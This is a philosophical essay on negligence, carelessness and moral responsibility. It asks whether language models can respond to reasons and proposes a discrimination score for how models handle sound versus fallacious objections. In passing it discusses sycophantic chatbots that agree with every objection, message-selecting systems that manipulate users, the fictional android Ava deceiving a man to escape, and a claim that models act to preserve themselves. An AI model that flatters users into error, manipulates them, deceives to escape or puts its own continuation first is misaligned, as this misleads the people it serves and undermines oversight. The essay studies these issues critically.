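King concludes that people like Nate are not responsible for the harm they do. He starts from ordinary cases, such as a man who punches a bartender and is responsible at least partly because he knows what he is doing. A drunk driver may not know what he is doing when he crashes, but we can trace the crash to his decision to keep drinking. Nate made no comparable decision. He chose to turn on the radio but not to let it distract him, and a bird or the sunrise could have distracted him just as well. King thinks a special explanation for cases like Nate's would be ad hoc, since we are supposed to be attributing the same kind of responsibility to Nate as to the man who punches the bartender.

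King then compares Nate with Lenny, who is watching a film at a friend's house where people are lying on the floor. Lenny gets up for a soda and, distracted by the film, steps on someone's hand. Most of us would accept that he didn't mean to and leave it at that. Nate was inattentive in the same way, but was doing something more dangerous. King argues that the amount of harm can't make someone responsible who otherwise wouldn't be. For him, negligence is just inattention when the expected harm is high, because the possible injuries are serious or likely. Firing a gun carelessly in Manhattan is negligent, whereas doing so in the middle of Montana may be merely inadvertent.

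Moore and Hurd are also sceptics. They attribute negligence to selfishness, stupidity, weakness and clumsiness, which makes it hard to see what single fault all negligent people could share. In *The Innocence of Negligence*, Hurd (2016) argues that nobody has shown negligence to be morally blameworthy. She thinks civil courts are imposing strict liability, or liability without fault, when they make negligent people pay.

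The best reply appeals to capacities again. Simester points out that even if we are culpable for wrongs we choose, it doesn't follow that we are culpable only for those. Rudy-Hiller likewise says that culpability can be "unwitting all the way down". Simester's account of responsible agents can also meet King's demand for a single explanation. We can hold people to account because they have the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. The man who punches the bartender uses this capacity badly, and Nate fails to use part of it. Both fall short in their response to reasons, so the explanation isn't ad hoc.

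This reply implies that Lenny was a little careless too, but I doubt that is much of a problem. Lenny would presumably apologise, and his friend might tell him to watch where he is going. King objects that if people were responsible for inadvertent harm, they would also be responsible for inadvertent good, and nobody deserves praise for doing good by accident. But the capacity reading explains the difference. We criticise someone who does harm through inattention because she failed to use her capacity to respond to reasons. Someone who does good by accident hasn't used her capacity to respond to the reasons for doing it either, so there is nothing to praise.

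The sceptics are still right that a lapse may reveal little about a person's values. The devoted mother may have loved her child as much as other parents do. If she had a fair opportunity to remember, we could say that she should have been more careful, but it would be cruel to add that she didn't care. An unused capacity therefore seems enough to justify modest criticism, but serious moral blame seems to require something more, most plausibly a lack of concern.

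### Careless influence without a careless mind

The functional reading requires neither a capacity nor a lack of concern. Klenk's formula in *Rethinking Manipulation* depends only on whether the purpose of revealing reasons explains the choice of means, and doesn't mention what the influencer thinks, wants or could have done. We often give explanations of this kind without supposing that a mind is at work, as when we say that flowers have bright petals because bright petals attract bees.

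Suppose a company tests two messages on its customers. One explains what they would lose by cancelling their subscriptions, and the other makes them feel guilty about leaving. The company keeps whichever gets more people to renew. If the explanation wins, it may be because customers saw a good reason in it, in which case revealing reasons helped cause its success. But the company was selecting for renewals and would have kept the other message if it had worked better. Anyone applying the functional reading has to consider what the message was selected for, as well as what made it effective. A program could run the same trial on its own, with thousands of messages that nobody at the company ever reads.

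The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors defend a related view in *Manipulative Machines*, and they also try to do without intentions. On Cardiff University's blog, they describe a difficulty for this approach. Someone unwittingly gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. An account without intentions should exclude this case while still counting what some algorithms do as manipulation. One way is to ask why the influence exists. A social media feed may have certain features because they keep people looking at it, whereas the other person didn't act as they did because of the effect on Daniel.

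Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulators to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitters, people who don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk's example is Iago, who persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Iago plans the deception carefully, but he doesn't care whether Othello sees any genuine reasons, as long as Othello does what he wants.

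That comparison suits a schemer better than a program, but most of Klenk's chapter is about the victims. He discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android, Ava, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape. Klenk argues that Caleb is a victim of manipulation whether or not Ava really has intentions, because an injustice explains what he did. Likewise, the way Othello came to his belief would be just as wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

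This is useful for showing that people can suffer from an influence whatever produced it, but the definition is too broad. Klenk applies it to a city where low underpasses keep some residents from reaching the public beach, and says that the architecture manipulates those residents. It seems more accurate to say that it excludes them. In any case, we can't judge whether the influencer was careless based only on what happened to the victim.

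### The reply that an absence is not a failure

One objection to the functional reading, as with the kitten, is that something that cannot reveal reasons has not failed to reveal them. Klenk himself says in a note to the 2022 chapter that he is no longer sure whether technology's inability to care about our reasons makes it manipulative, as he argued in 2020, or means that the concept of manipulation doesn't apply to it.

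The doubt is hard to avoid if manipulators violate a norm, as the 2022 chapter says they do. Klenk imagines Iago playing chess with Othello and making moves that suggest an attack on the wrong side of the board. Iago presumably doesn't care whether Othello sees his reasons, but Klenk denies that this is manipulation, because no norm of chess requires him to care. Manipulation therefore requires both indifference and a norm that applies to the influencer. If norms of care apply only to those who can follow them, a program that can't grasp reasons doesn't violate one.

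If the functional reading drops the norm, as Klenk's later formula does, the chess moves count as manipulation unless there is another reason to exclude them. A better response is to apply the standard to the influence, or to the thing that produces it, without suggesting that the thing could have tried harder. A misleading map is a bad map because of what we use maps for, even though no map can make an effort. Similarly, if we use a program to advise people, we can expect its advice to help them see their reasons, and can call that advice defective if the program selects its words only for their effect. We don't rely on kittens for advice, which may be why it seems odd to call a kitten's mewing careless.

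### Two uses of "careless"

"Careless" can describe conduct or blame someone for it, as the case of the burning haystack showed. Influence is careless in the descriptive sense if it wasn't designed or selected to show people their reasons. Calling it careless in the blaming sense means that the influencer should have done better.

This removes much of the apparent conflict between the functional reading and the capacity reading. Suppose a recommendation system that can't grasp reasons at all promotes extremist videos because people keep watching them. We can call its influence careless without blaming the system. The people who built it may be to blame, since they could have made it select for something else. Klenk allows that there may be victims of manipulation without any manipulator, but adds that we can still ask whether those who invent and deploy the technology are responsible. He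 thinks the more important question is who ought to prevent such manipulation in future.

The distinction also narrows King's disagreement with Hart to the question of blame. King can accept that Nate's driving fell below a standard, and call it negligent because it was inattentive and very dangerous, but still deny that Nate is to blame.

But the distinction leaves open whether blame depends on an unused capacity, a lack of concern or both. The concern reading still raises questions about capacity. If a lack of concern were enough for blame, we would have to blame thermostats, so the reading presumably applies only to things that are able to care. Greenberg also requires that a belief result from, or be open to influence by, a process that responds to reasons.

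We therefore can't settle whether a language model is itself open to criticism just by describing how its words were selected. We would also need to know whether it can respond to reasons and, on the concern reading, whether it can care about anything. The table lists what each reading requires.

| Reading | What the influencer must be capable of | What makes the influence careless | Can something unable to respond to reasons be careless? | Use of "careless" |
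|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity reading | Responding reliably to reasons, including other people's, with a fair opportunity to do so | The influencer doesn't use this capacity when we could reasonably expect it to | No | Blame |
| Concern reading | Caring about others or about the truth; Greenberg and Simester also require a capacity to respond to reasons | The influencer's failure shows too little concern | Not on Greenberg's or Simester's version | Blame |
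| Functional reading | Only influencing people towards some goal | Revealing reasons was not what the means were selected for | Yes | Description |

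## What a capacity to respond to reasons consists in

If only something that can respond to reasons can be careless, we need to know what this ability is before we can look for it in a language model. To tell whether someone has the ability, we need to know how they would have responded if their reasons had been different, as well as what they did on a single occasion.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, think people have the control that moral responsibility requires when their action comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation. They assess the process rather than the person because someone who is normally reasonable may still act from an irresistible urge. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine different reasons,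 and ask whether the person would have acted differently.

### The price of a concert ticket

Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn those reasons into choices and actions. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate both with a concert ticket. Helen considers whether she can afford to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic, and buys a ticket for $50. If the price had been much higher, she would have had sufficient reason not to buy it. Failing to recognise that reason would have been a failure of receptivity, while recognising it and buying the ticket anyway would have been a failure of reactivity.

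Helen's mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operated and she had sufficient reason not to buy a ticket, she would see the reason and not buy one. Few of us are like this. If the ticket had cost $300, Helen might have bought it even though she knew she needed the money for rent. We would hold her responsible for giving in to temptation, so responsibility can't require strong responsiveness. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the desire to steal, but doesn't.

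Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which Helen has sufficient reason not to buy, recognises it, and for that reason doesn't buy. She meets this condition if she would have refused to pay $5 million. But she would still meet it if she would have refused at $5 million and bought at $6 million, and we would then wonder whether she understood prices at all. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

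They therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which sets a stricter standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Helen must recognise reasons in a pattern that someone else could understand. If an interviewer asked her about one price after another, her answers should make sense given her tastes, her beliefs and her other plans for the money, and they should have some basis in reality. She may make a few mistakes. Reactivity requires only that there is one possible situation in which she would act on a reason she had recognised.

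### Whether one reaction shows an ability to react to any reason

Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they believe it is "all of a piece". They think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. On this view, if Helen would have turned down a $5 million ticket because of its price, she was also able to turn down the $300 one.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected to this with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred's family has tried persuasion and many incentives, but he stays at home even on the day of his daughter's wedding. The only thing he fears more than going out is a raging fire. If his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Fred therefore seems to satisfy the condition on reactivity, although only something as frightening as a fire would get him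 out of the house.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but deny that he is to blame. They want to distinguish him from people who have no control, such as someone whose brain a manipulator is stimulating. This doesn't help the capacity reading of carelessness, which is about criticism, though it may be a reasonable use of "responsible". If we shouldn't criticise Fred for missing the wedding, then the ability that the fire reveals isn't the one we criticise careless people for not using.

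Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, later became open to a stronger condition with "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions to the most remote possibilities might not count. He still thought that reactivity could be all of a piece, since someone who can react to any reason may find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) rejects this claim, arguing from psychopathy that reactivity divides into at least two systems.

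Mele's objection seems right. Fred's reaction to a fire is some evidence of what he can do, but little evidence of how he reacts to ordinary incentives. To know whether Helen could have turned down the $300 ticket, we should look at whether she usually resists temptations of about that size. A reliable capacity requires an intelligible pattern of reactivity as well as of receptivity.

Receptivity can also have gaps. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but cannot see yours as one. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism responds to reasons in nearly every other case, yet it seems wrong to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

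Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the mechanism must be able to recognise the very reason that was present. One could reply that reasons come in types, and that anyone who can recognise one reason of a type can recognise the others. We wouldn't believe a friend who said he saw why he should keep a promise to Jim but not why he should keep one to Jill. But someone who can recognise many reasons might still be unable to recognise any of the type that was present.

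A language model that detects errors in arithmetic may not detect a misleading use of statistics. Before we say that it could have recognised a particular bad argument, we should test it on arguments with the same kind of flaw.

### Beliefs, and the processes that produce them

Fischer and Ravizza's account is about actions, whereas most experiments on language models test whether they change an answer, which is more like changing a belief. According to Greenberg, philosophers have given two accounts of what it is for a belief to respond to reasons. Some say that a belief responds to reasons if the person would revise it once they no longer had reason to hold it. Others, including McCormick and McHugh, who draw on Fischer and Ravizza, say that a belief responds to reasons if it comes from a process, such as perception, memory or conscious reasoning, that tends to produce beliefs the person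 would revise in this way.

The two versions often agree. Helen believes that her concert starts at eight because she read it on the ticket, and she would have believed it started at seven if that time had been on the ticket. But suppose the orchestra emails her that the start has moved to seven, and she skims the email, misses the change, and arrives an hour late. Her belief was no longer sensitive to her reasons, because she kept it after the email had removed her reason for it. Yet it came from reading and memory, which normally keep her beliefs about concerts accurate.

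The capacity reading depends on the version about processes. We think Helen was careless because she reads emails well enough to have noticed the new time. We can use the version about sensitivity to say that her belief failed to respond to the email, but not whether she could have done better.

In people, receptivity and reactivity are harder to separate when it comes to beliefs. Someone who sees that the evidence against her view is decisive has usually given up the view already. The difference can be easier to see in a language model, which may write that an objection is mistaken and then change its answer anyway.

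### General abilities and what masks them

When Helen skimmed the email, she still had the ability to read. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call such abilities generic and contrast them with specific ones. Jian may be able to hit a home run but unable to hit one on the next pitch. He keeps his generic ability while he is asleep or has no bat, though he can't use it then.

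Something masks an ability when it stops the ability from showing without taking it away. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. If she answers the same questions easily once she is calm, the nerves masked her knowledge. If she still can't answer them, we start to doubt that she had the knowledge. The best way to tell a masked ability from a missing one is to remove whatever we think is masking it and test for it again.

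Some masks take away a person's fair opportunity to use the capacity, which carelessness also requires. Others, such as Helen's impatience with long emails, are part of what we criticise when we call someone careless.

### What to hold fixed in a language model

Applying Fischer and Ravizza's test to a language model requires deciding what its mechanism is. Training leaves the model with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely it is to continue a text in one way rather than another. A company that offers the model to the public usually adds instructions that the user doesn't see, which may give it a persona, such as a cheerful shop assistant. Many models also have a setting that controls how much text they can write to work through a problem before they answer. A model with the same weights can respond very differently when the instructions or this setting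 change.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this as largely a matter of convention. They count whatever researchers hold fixed in all their tests as part of the model, and researchers currently vary the instructions routinely, so the instructions are background conditions. They think it makes sense to speak of a new model when the surrounding software becomes complicated enough, for instance by linking many calls to a model.

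A narrower choice is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks this "virtual instance" is the best candidate for a subject that persists over time, because it carries forward information from earlier in the conversation. She also argues that current models show some responsiveness to reasons, for example when they weigh honesty against helpfulness. She requires only weak responsiveness, a test Helen would have passed even if she had been willing to pay $6 million for her ticket.

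Researchers who study the inside of models use "mechanism" in yet another way. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), it typically refers to a "circuit", the part of the network that causes a particular behaviour. This sense is perhaps closest to what Fischer and Ravizza meant, since they were interested in the process that actually produces an action. But it is useful in practice only when researchers have found the circuit.

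Suppose a phone company instructs its chatbot never to contradict a customer. A customer objects to a correct bill, and the chatbot agrees that the bill is wrong. Without the instruction, the same weights would have produced a polite defence of the bill. If the mechanism behind the reply is the weights alone, the chatbot could have responded appropriately to the customer's bad argument, and the instruction masked this ability. If the mechanism includes the instruction, the chatbot would have agreed with any objection, so it wasn't responding to reasons.

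We would have little doubt that a human employee with the same orders could tell whether a bill is correct, even though his employer had made it hard for him to say so. This comparison is a good reason to attribute the general ability to the weights and to treat the instructions as part of the circumstances, which affect whether there was a fair opportunity to use it. A customer deciding whether to trust the chatbot, however, needs to know how the weights perform with the instructions the company actually gave. Harding and Sharadin also allow for such "deployment-specific" abilities.

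Instructions and objections both reach the model as text, so it can be hard to tell the mechanism from the reasons it responds to. The price of Helen's ticket is clearly one of her reasons and not part of how she deliberates. But if the company's instructions state that customers are usually right about their bills, that sentence might be part of the mechanism or evidence given to the mechanism. Researchers therefore need to decide before a test which text they will hold fixed. To study how a model responds to objections, they can keep the instructions, persona and reasoning setting the same while varying the objections, and then repeat the whole test with different settings.

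### Harding and Sharadin's test for an ability

Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Philosophers have long explained human abilities this way. Since it is controversial whether a model can try to do anything, they replace trying with a claim about explanation. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across many questions that if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, then the model succeeds.

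They use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, to explain why the definition needs to be so elaborate. Kevin might judge one vase correctly by luck, so we have to test him on many. He might fail in bad lighting even though he has the ability. He might also get every vase right without the ability, because he has memorised the labels or because he is sorting the vases by condition and the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

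Language models can succeed by coincidence too. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues, whose work Harding and Sharadin cite, found that three simple rules of thumb could largely explain its success. One was to assume that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples the researchers designed to make the rules give the wrong answer.

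Harding and Sharadin suggest finding out what an output is directed at by changing the question in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked to add 23 and 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed always to output 57 will also give the right sum, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change.

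They discard the outputs that fail this check and measure how often the model succeeds in the rest. If an output is an attempt to weigh an objection, for example, it should change when we repair a fallacy in the objection and stay the same when we merely reword it. A model that agrees with every objection fails this check, so its outputs aren't attempts to weigh objections and can't be used to measure how well it would weigh them. A model might therefore agree with everything its users say and still have an unused capacity to assess arguments well.

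But the model must attempt the task under some conditions, or there is nothing to count. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a model that attempts it on only a narrow range of questions. Their definition is also permissive, since it requires only one set of background conditions in which the model succeeds. Fred, too, leaves his house under one set of conditions. If a model assessed objections properly only after pages of coaching that no ordinary user would write, it would be strange to call it careless for failing without them. When we judge carelessness, the conditions should be reasonably close to those in which people use the model.

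### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists draw a similar contrast between competence and performance, which goes back to Noam Chomsky (1965). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the distinction to argue for "species-fair" comparisons, which would help to show whether a machine fails because it lacks a capacity or only because of a superficial obstacle.

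Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction. In their view, researchers are quick to say that a successful model may lack competence, but slow to consider that a failing one may have it. The form of the task is one of several things that can mask a model's competence. Hu and Frank tested whether models rank "every child has studied" above "every child have studied". Asking the models which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* similarly describes a model that can't use the required format to answer a question about someone's false belief, but assigns a suitable probability to the right answer.

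Comparisons with people can be unfair for the same reason. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also have too little computation to work out an answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step of processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because one of the two was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Similarly, people can fail at a sum in their heads but succeed with pen and paper. A model that has to reply to an objection at once may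 likewise accept a fallacy that it would have caught by writing out its reasoning first.

Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making mistakes because answers it had memorised earlier in training interfered. It did well on new sums only after further training had removed the memorised answers. A tendency to agree with users could interfere with a model's assessment of their arguments in much the same way.

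One could wrongly excuse every failure by saying that something masked the capacity. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or surpass the average person on puzzles such as working out what should happen to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, while Webb and colleagues blamed the counting that a shuffled alphabet requires. Both explanations fit the poor scores. Deciding between them would require helping the models with counting and seeing whether they then solved the puzzles.

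We can also quantify how much a failure shows. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, describes a model from educational testing that gives each question a slip rate, s, and a guess rate, g. The slip rate is the probability that someone with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and the guess rate is the probability that someone without them answers correctly. Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.5, as it would be for a guess on a yes-or-no question. A wrong answer is then five times as likely from someone without the skills, which is far from conclusive, but nine right answers out of ten are about forty times as likely from someone who has them.

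This calculation assumes that the slips are independent. But an instruction that masks a model's ability may cause every failure in the test, so ten failures under the same instructions may be hardly better evidence than one. This is another reason to repeat the test with different settings.

### Three models and twenty objections

In a hypothetical test, three language models each answer twenty questions and then face an objection to every answer. Ten of the objections are sound and point out a mistake, while the other ten use a fallacy to attack a correct answer. Model A always revises its answer, Model B never does, and Model C mostly revises when the objection is sound.

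A common way to score such a test is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge. Here that is simply the share of unsound objections it accepts. We can define a model's discrimination as its revision rate for sound objections minus its revision rate for unsound ones:

D = r(sound) − r(unsound)

| Model | Revisions after sound objections | Revisions after unsound objections | Flip rate | Discrimination |
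|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.7 |

B has the best flip rate of the three, but it keeps its correct answers only because it keeps all its answers, including the ten that were wrong. The flip rate also cannot distinguish C from a model that ignores the content of the objections and revises one answer in five at random. Both would have a flip rate of about 20%, but the random model's discrimination would be close to zero.

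Testing only sound objections would be just as misleading. A would get a perfect score and even appear strongly responsive, since it revises its answer whenever there is sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza exclude A only because their definition requires an agent to recognise the reason and act on it, and the revisions alone don't show whether A does this. A's revisions after unsound objections show that it would have revised its answers anyway.

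Discrimination can run from −1 to 1, and a model would have a negative score if it revised its answers more often in response to fallacies than to good arguments. Even with so few questions, C's score of 0.7 is unlikely to be luck, because a model that in effect tossed a coin each time would score that high in only about one test in 800. A report should also give the two revision rates, since a model that accepted seven sound objections and no unsound ones would also score 0.7 but would revise its answers less often than C.

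C's score might instead reflect how certain it is of its answers. In this test, the sound objections are always to wrong answers, and a model may be less certain of those than of its right ones. C might therefore give up its wrong answers whenever someone challenges them, however bad the argument. To check this, researchers could object to each wrong answer in two separate conversations, using a sound argument in one and a fallacy in the other. If C revises equally often in both, it is responding to the challenge rather than to the argument.

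A may have the capacity despite its score of zero. Suppose we rerun the test, telling A to check each step of an objection before replying, and it accepts nine of the sound objections and one of the unsound ones. Its discrimination rises to 0.8, which is good evidence that its weights could support this all along. If the score stays near zero under every reasonable setting we try, it is more likely that A can't tell sound objections from unsound ones. The new instructions must leave A to judge the objections itself. Telling A which ones contain a fallacy would also raise its score, but would show only that A can follow instructions.

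## Whether tracking reasons amounts to responding to them

A critic could accept that a model has a high discrimination score and still deny that it responds to reasons. A smoke alarm tracks smoke, in the sense that its behaviour varies with whether smoke is there. Smoke is a good reason to leave a building, but the alarm doesn't treat it as a reason for anything. Language models track much subtler things, and philosophers disagree about whether a system that tracked reasons well enough would also be responding to them.

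### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. We aren't describing what goes on inside them. Robert Brandom turned this into a theory of meaning, on which anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. If I tell you the bridge is closed, you can ask how I know and hold me to whatever follows, such as that the bus will be late. I have to take the claim back if it conflicts with something else I am sure of.

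Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses this account to argue that language models don't give reasons at all. He relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in a way that fits one. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 but writes 1,004 after 1,000. We want to say the pupil has made a mistake, yet his behaviour is regular, since it fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". For Brandom, it is a mistake because the pupil takes part in a practice in which other people can correct him.

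Sambrotta thinks models only conform to patterns. Adults who correct a child's sentences hold the child answerable for what she said, whereas developers adjust a model's weights until the text they want becomes more likely. He accepts that training on human feedback involves some correction, but thinks the model still learns only which words tend to follow which. He therefore calls its outputs "simulations of assertion" and thinks users who treat them as real assertions are playing a kind of make-believe. He also rejects the milder view that models resemble young children, who can make claims in a partial way, because he thinks models aren't sensitive to the norms of inference at all.

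That last claim is doubtful. If a model accepts a valid objection and rejects a nearly identical one that contains a fallacy, it is sensitive to whether a conclusion follows, even if it learned this from statistics about words. The social part of the objection is harder to answer. A commitment is a status, like being in debt, and skill at reasoning isn't enough to give a model that status. But if people give one another this status by holding each other to what they say, whether a model has it depends partly on whether people do the same with the model. Users already point out chatbots' contradictions and ask them to justify their claims. It is less clear that users can hold a chatbot to what it said once the conversation is over and it has no record of it.

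Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to a single answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested it by pushing the model towards morally loaded vocabulary, then stipulating a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it didn't clearly take back what it had said. One answer can't tell us much about models in general, but the method is useful because it lets us check part of Brandom's standard, namely whether a speaker who gives up a claim also gives up whatever depended on it.

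### Derived intentionality

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) raises a different objection, about whether a model's words mean anything to the model. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". If you see a dog in a yard and think "there is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog, and you are mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer's reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet says your thought has intrinsic intentionality, while the reading has only derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who built and use the thermometer.

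Keshet's argument also involves free will, which he equates with the kind of agency described in the first two steps. Without that part, it runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can take on commitments is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither of these features.
4. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible.

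Keshet devotes most of his argument to the third step. He points out that a model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually picks one partly at random. This can give different answers to the same question, but he argues that a random pick isn't a choice. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning, since a model might produce several solutions to a problem and keep the most common one without treating them as competing reasons.

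Keshet is right that randomness adds no control, but the capacity to respond to reasons doesn't depend on randomness. Developers can set a model to always pick the most probable word, and it can still reply differently to good and bad objections.

His answer to Fischer and Ravizza is less convincing. He accepts that a process which responds to reasons could be enough for control, but says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour instead. Both descriptions can be true. We could describe Helen's decision about the concert ticket entirely in terms of her nerve cells, and it would still be true that she would have refused to pay $5 million. Sekatskaya makes the related point that we can't work out how a model predicts text just from knowing that developers trained it to do so. The best way to predict text may be to build an internal model of what the text is about.

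There is some evidence that this happens. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists included neither the rules nor any description of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, known as a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

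Keshet could reply that the researchers supplied the meaning, since they knew about the board and built the probe to look for it. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that what a model writes depends on internal states of this kind, so the states affect its output even when nobody is reading them. And according to one family of theories, an internal state represents something because a selection process favoured states that carried information about it. Training is such a process, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the resulting states.

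Representing a board is still much less than having a belief. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann earlier criticised probes meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence, partly because the probes failed even on simple negated sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for beliefs and desires. So Keshet may be right that current models lack commitments, but the comparison with a thermometer understates what goes on inside them.

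### Normative competence

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) agree that acting from a principle is more than acting in accordance with it, but deny that the difference requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that persons have a sense of justice. A sense of justice is the ability to understand principles of fair cooperation, apply them and be moved to act on them, which makes it a kind of normative competence.

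On their reading of Rawls, understanding a principle means knowing what it says and roughly what justifies it. Applying it means being able to judge, for example, whether a proposed law would violate some group's basic liberties. Neither seems to require any particular feeling. Being moved by a principle is a harder case because it involves a desire, and some philosophers think that desiring something includes being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of it. Others think that desiring something only requires being disposed to bring it about, and a machine without feelings could have that disposition.

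Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are describing what is possible in principle. They don't think any current system has this competence, and they doubt that a language model on its own ever will. They expect designers would have to build it in deliberately, partly because a sense of justice has to last.

Sekatskaya is more willing to credit current models with responding to reasons. On her view, models that are weakly responsive to reasons and act to preserve themselves are already "emergent agents", though free agency would require a stable personality and lasting memory. She imagines having to assess a friend's mediocre novel honestly while remaining a helpful friend. She argues that no exact algorithm can produce the right compromise, so a model that manages it must be able to track what people want. She then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its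 own.

Tracking reasons doesn't seem to be enough for responding to them. A con artist tracks very closely what his victims want, but doesn't treat their wishes as reasons to help them. Likewise, a model could predict which criticisms would hurt a novelist without treating the hurt as a reason to be gentle.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a harder test than weak responsiveness. He points out that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it. People who do too little about climate change may still be committed to doing more, if they accept criticism and are prepared to try harder. He suggests we can find out whether a machine is committed to a norm, without reading its mind, by looking for "meta-reflection", the capacity to keep doing as well as one's resources allow by changing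 strategy when those resources change.

Suppose an accountant has a day to check a company's books, and her manager then cuts the time to an hour. If she is committed to finding errors, she will turn to the largest and most suspicious payments. If she is only following a routine, she will start on page one as usual and stop when the hour is up. Researchers could similarly limit how much a language model can write before it replies to an objection. A model committed to getting the answer right should use the space to check the weakest step. Fleig-Goldstein would measure the strength of the commitment by the limits at which the model stops adapting.

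He claims that meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for a commitment, though not that this is what "commitment" means. It is probably not sufficient. A chess program that searches fewer moves ahead when it is short of time has at least some of this capacity, and few people would say it is committed to playing well. But the test could show what a system is aiming at. The vote-seeking politician, given less time to prepare, would keep the arguments that win votes rather than the sound ones.

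### The facsimile problem

Even if machines could respond to reasons, we would still need to know whether a given answer came from doing so. Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities called this the facsimile problem in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues therefore count a model as morally competent only if it gives appropriate answers on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate.

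According to a UAB Reporter (2026) article about the work, language models have already been trained on the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. A good answer to a famous dilemma is therefore weak evidence of competence. The team recommends testing models on new cases, with versions of each case that differ in only one respect. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning her surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when the party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday.

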